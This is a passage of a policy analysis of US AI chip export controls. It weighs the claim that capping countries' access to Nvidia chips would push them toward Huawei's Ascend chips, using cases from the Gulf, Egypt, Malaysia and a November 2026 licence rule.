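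China's commerce ministry objected that the guidance undermined the trade truce the two countries had just reached in Geneva. On 21 May it warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A company with business in both countries therefore had reason to fear both using Ascends and publicly refusing them. It could probably have avoided both risks by ordering from Nvidia without giving a reason.

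The guidance did not depend on ending the Diffusion Rule, so a government that kept the caps could also have issued it. It would have done far more to deter companies that still wanted Nvidia's chips than state bodies with little American business to lose. BIS would have found it hard to punish a foreign defence ministry, for instance.

### The comparison with 5G

Smith's warning drew on Huawei's success in telecoms. Huawei became the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment by selling good products below its European rivals' prices, and Chinese state banks lent many of its foreign customers the money to buy them. Huawei could also deliver in volume, because TSMC could make its advanced chips until the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access in 2020.

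Judging by the subsidised offers Smith described, Huawei probably still has the financing in AI, but a loan does not help a buyer if Huawei has no chips to deliver.

Whether Huawei could compete on price is less clear. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei could be competitive for some work, such as running a chatbot. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, likewise found that Chinese chips had historically been competitive on cost but available only in smaller quantities. Subsidies could lower Huawei's prices further, but in 2026 its Chinese customers were paying more each month for chips it could not make fast enough, so it had little commercial reason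 to offer discounts abroad.

The comparison with Huawei's telecoms equipment fails on supply, at least up to 2027. A first sale is also harder for Huawei's Ascend chips than it was in telecoms, because an AI developer who moves from Nvidia to Ascend has to adapt and retest software. Mobile networks follow international standards, so a phone works with a Huawei base station as well as with one from Ericsson, and subscribers rarely notice a change of supplier.

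### Orders, models and time

Modest foreign sales might have helped Huawei improve, but probably only a little. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding customers kept exposing its weaknesses, and Epoch AI thinks the same process could make Huawei's CANN software competitive. But it expects the useful feedback to come from Chinese AI developers, who push the hardware hardest and have few alternatives. Those developers would have used Huawei's Ascend chips with or without the Diffusion Rule. Foreign orders also would not have added much revenue while Huawei could sell every chip at home.

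China can also export AI without exporting chips. A Chinese cloud company can rent out computing power from data centres in China, but that uses the same scarce chips. It could instead build data centres abroad, but in late 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran one with a large cluster of AI chips.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much easier to export than chips because each copy costs China almost nothing. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The critics are right that China could offer such models immediately. But DeepSeek won those users in the United States, which had no cap, so a shortage of American chips cannot explain its success there.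 Caps might have made Chinese models somewhat more attractive to companies that wanted to run their own, since efficient open models do more with a limited number of chips, but those chips would still mostly be Nvidia's.

The critics' best reply is that Huawei's supply limits are temporary. Analysts expect CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The rule's cap for a single country would then be less than half a percent of Huawei's annual output.

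Defenders of the rule can answer that its allocations ended in 2027, before most of that growth. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that China is unlikely to send scarce chips to data centres overseas while it falls further behind at home. Epoch AI's forecast supports the defenders' point about timing. It projects that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Such forecasts deserve some caution, since estimates of Huawei's production for 2025 alone differ by a factor of four, but even four times the projected output would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

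This answer works only if the caps were temporary too. A government that expected them to last might have accepted a few weak Ascend chips in 2026 to be early in line for better ones. If Washington had renewed the same caps for 2028 to 2030, Huawei could have had many more chips to offer countries that reached their caps.

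## What countries did in 2025 and 2026

From 13 January to 13 May 2025, governments in Tier 2 expected the Diffusion Rule's caps to take effect. Many were furious, especially Gulf states with close economic and military ties to Washington, according to CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, because the rule split EU members between Tier 1 and Tier 2. The Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that Washington should want to sell it chips without limits.

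These governments were asking for more American chips, and there is no sign that any of them bought Chinese ones instead. Even 15 months later, Huawei had yet to complete a confirmed sale of its Ascend chips abroad, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). But this is only weak evidence against the critics, because four months is too short for most governments to plan a data centre and sign a contract for it, and a buyer could reasonably wait to see whether the new administration would keep the rule.

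### The Gulf deals

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United States announced deals that CFR estimated could let the UAE and Saudi Arabia import more than a million advanced chips. If all were B200s, a million chips would have a combined TPP of 36 billion, about 23 times the two countries' ordinary caps combined.

The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 counts as one processor about as powerful as a B200, each company's limit was 1.26 billion TPP, 60% more than the ordinary cap for a whole country.

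The Diffusion Rule could have allowed these sales. G42's purchases would have fitted within the 2025 allowance for a national validated end user if BIS had approved G42 as one. (Some people use "GB300" for a unit with two processors, which would double the total, and G42 would have had to wait for the larger allowances of 2026.) So these licences are weak evidence of what the UAE would have done on reaching its cap.

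A licence also doesn't show that any chips have arrived. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in its UAE data centres under licences from the Biden administration, and that it had new permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, roughly half the ordinary country cap.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its rules for the UAE further by moving the country into the same export group as core US allies, which let G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 buy Nvidia and AMD chips without individual licences, according to Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*.

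Huawei had been one of G42's important suppliers until the US government made G42 remove its Chinese equipment as a condition of a 2024 investment from Microsoft. The government got this concession by offering American technology under strict conditions, which is also how the Diffusion Rule's approved-company routes would have worked.

The concession covered one company, and the Gulf states have kept other Chinese partners. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee 2026) describes dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and the UAE or Saudi Arabia since 2018, but much of this work is in surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest contract with a public price is a $206 million joint venture from 2022. The Gulf states have bought their most powerful chips from the United States and other technology from China. Sacks had warned that rejecting them would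 drive them to China, but they might well have made the same split if the United States had sold them somewhat fewer chips.

### Huawei's early offers

Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors in 2025. Stan reports that the company offered only its second-best model because it was making too few of the better 910C. None of these offers led to a completed sale.

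Malaysia briefly seemed to be an exception. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend-powered servers by 2026. Sacks responded on X that Chinese AI technology had arrived and that the administration had dropped the rule just in time. But the deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks within a day, and the trade ministry then said the project belonged to a private company and had no government backing.

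The timing partly supports Sacks's reading, since the plan probably took shape while Malaysia still expected a cap. But Malaysian buyers could still import Nvidia's chips without a licence that spring, and a company might have chosen Huawei for its price or its help with construction. BIS had also warned the world about Ascend chips the week before, which may explain why the government distanced itself so quickly.

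Huawei has looked for customers elsewhere too. In June 2026, the head of its Latin American cloud business said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips there, but gave no timeline because the chips were "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The plan was to run the chips in Huawei's own cloud, so Brazilian or Mexican customers would have rented computing power and could have switched providers more easily than if they had bought the hardware. Huawei also promoted the 950 series in 2025 in South Korea, which was in Tier 1 and would have had no cap under the rule.

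### Egypt's tender

The most detailed Huawei offer to become public came in August 2026, when the company bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. According to Adeli, the centres would support military, surveillance and other public systems, including a national population database. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run the models. It promised to finish in 12 months.

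2,008 Ascend 950s, at about 8,000 TPP each, would provide 16 million TPP, as much as about 1,000 H100s. That is 2% of the Diffusion Rule's ordinary country cap. The rule's small-order exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, so Egypt could have bought more computing power than this from Nvidia without using any of its cap.

The State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September. Xi and President Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI. But after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium of data centre developers, and on 9 September he announced a $1 billion data centre that would use Nvidia's technology.

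Lee treats this as a victory for Washington, but it did not necessarily settle the tender. Vodafone Business, the African technology group Cassava and the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy Electric had signed the agreement for the centre a day earlier. Cassava will rent out the computing power and Vodafone will bring in business customers, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). Huawei had bid to build the government's own military and administrative systems, so Egypt could in principle accept both. But Huawei shelved its global rollout that month, which makes an early delivery to Cairo doubtful whatever the government decided.

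The Nvidia centre does give the critics some support. Lee gives its size as 200 megawatts, and Williams says it will start with 20. If each of Nvidia's newest chips needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, 20 megawatts could power 10,000 of them. Together they would have about 360 million TPP, a little under half of Egypt's ordinary cap. At 200 megawatts, the centre could hold chips with more than four times the TPP allowed under the cap. The Diffusion Rule would thus have let the Americans make an attractive first offer, but they would have needed an approved company to run the centre in order to promise it at full size.

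American companies have continued to announce projects in Egypt. In November, the US technology company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom announced another AI data centre near Cairo, worth $750 million, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026).

### Malaysia's national AI project

In September 2026 Malaysia was again considering Huawei chips, this time for a government AI project. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) described a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) programme to give the country more control over its national data. According to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, state-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country.

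Malaysia's government was leaning toward Huawei's 910C, one of the chips BIS had named in its warning. Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. But Malaysia had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear.

The project was small enough to fit under the ordinary country cap. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, it could buy about 24,700. That many 910Cs would match roughly 20,000 H100s, or 40% of the cap. The real number would be lower, since the budget also has to pay for other equipment and for running the system. The cap could still have constrained the project if private data centres had used up Malaysia's allocation first, which is plausible in a country with more than a hundred approved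 data centre projects.

### Huawei's offers without caps

None of these buyers faced a cap. If Egypt had been under one in August 2026, the critics would probably have cited Huawei's bid as proof that they were right, but Huawei bid without a cap in place. A Huawei bid therefore cannot show that caps push countries toward China, unless such bids become more frequent or more successful when caps apply.

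Several governments considered Huawei in 2025 and 2026 while they could still buy from Nvidia, but Huawei completed no confirmed sale. It had few chips to spare, and Washington put pressure on buyers. The critics could argue that more governments would have considered Huawei if the caps had caused a shortage. That is probably true, but the caps would not have removed either obstacle to a sale.

Buyers also talked to Huawei for reasons that had little to do with how many American chips they could get. Malaysia wanted control over government data, and a person familiar with its discussions said it saw the choice as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (roughly, "Malaysia Considers Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning"). Egypt wanted computing power quickly, and Adeli thinks Huawei's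 offer was probably faster and cheaper than any American one.

A bid from Huawei can also improve a country's position with Washington. Within days of Huawei's bid in Egypt, the State Department was recruiting Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to compete. Whether or not Egypt intended this, other governments could see that inviting Huawei led American officials to seek competing offers. Egypt's case is less clear-cut than Malaysia's, though, because exports of advanced chips to Egypt had required a BIS licence since 2023, so doubts about American supply may have played some part even without a cap.

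### New licences for five countries

The closest thing to a real test of the claim began on 19 November 2026, when BIS started requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that companies would divert them to China. According to Morrison Foerster, companies with American headquarters don't need a licence, but the seller has to report the transaction.

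The same rule restricts remote access worldwide. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", quoted in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

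A licence requirement, unlike a cap, sets no total. Officials can approve a hundred thousand chips for Malaysia or none, depending on the buyer, and they can become stricter or more lenient without rewriting the rule. Under a cap, they would have had to refuse even a trustworthy buyer once the country's allocation was gone, but until then buyers would have known they could probably get chips. A Malaysian hospital with modest needs may therefore be less sure of getting chips now than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule, while a large company faces no fixed limit on how many it can buy.

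| Buyer in Malaysia | Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Approval as a universal validated end user, then up to 7% of its computing power in the country | No licence, but the seller must report the sale |
| Local company, small order | No licence for up to 1,700 H100s a year | Licence, since the small-order exception appears to have gone |
| Local company, large order | Licence within a country cap of 50,000 H100s, or a separate allowance as a national validated end user | Licence, with no fixed limit |

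For at least a few days, Nvidia's response to the new rule went further than the text required. The company told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro passed the message on to buyers. It was unclear whether the halt would last, but an industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* called it temporary. The halt gave buyers in these countries good reason to doubt their future supply, and Smith had argued that such doubt could send customers elsewhere.

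### Who turned to Chinese chips

So far, Chinese companies have made the clearest move to Chinese chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Many of the data centres in Southeast Asia served companies like these. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating capacity in the four Asian countries has known links to China, and that the share could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

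The November rule therefore differs from a cap, which would have left local customers competing for too few American chips. It may instead leave data centres with too few customers for the chips they have. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that some Asian operators are trying to rent their Nvidia capacity to American users and that rental prices for the B300 have fallen. A Malaysian company that needs computing power may find American chips easier to rent than before, which would give it little reason to buy from Huawei.

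Operators that depend on Chinese tenants have more reason to switch. Chen Jingwei, a data centre expert interviewed by Yicai Global, expects them either to find customers outside China or to try other hardware, including Chinese chips, which he says still need time to mature. Chinese tenants would already know how to use Huawei's Ascend chips. But Huawei would have to send scarce chips to Johor or Bangkok for companies in China to use remotely, when it could install them at home without the risk of American penalties.

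The rule may even leave Huawei with fewer chips to export. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that 23% of China's computing power in 2026 is rented abroad, and about two-thirds of the demand for it is in Southeast Asia. If Chinese companies lose much of that capacity, they will want more of Huawei's Ascend chips at home.

It is too early to know how local buyers will respond, since two weeks is not enough time to choose a new supplier. Malaysia's government has tried to keep its relationships with both the United States and China. It told data centres to comply with the American rules and ordered them not to deal with seven companies that Washington had blacklisted over suspected diversion. It also asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, because its own officials had no complete record. But on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not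 accept conditions that stopped China from investing or producing chips there, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).
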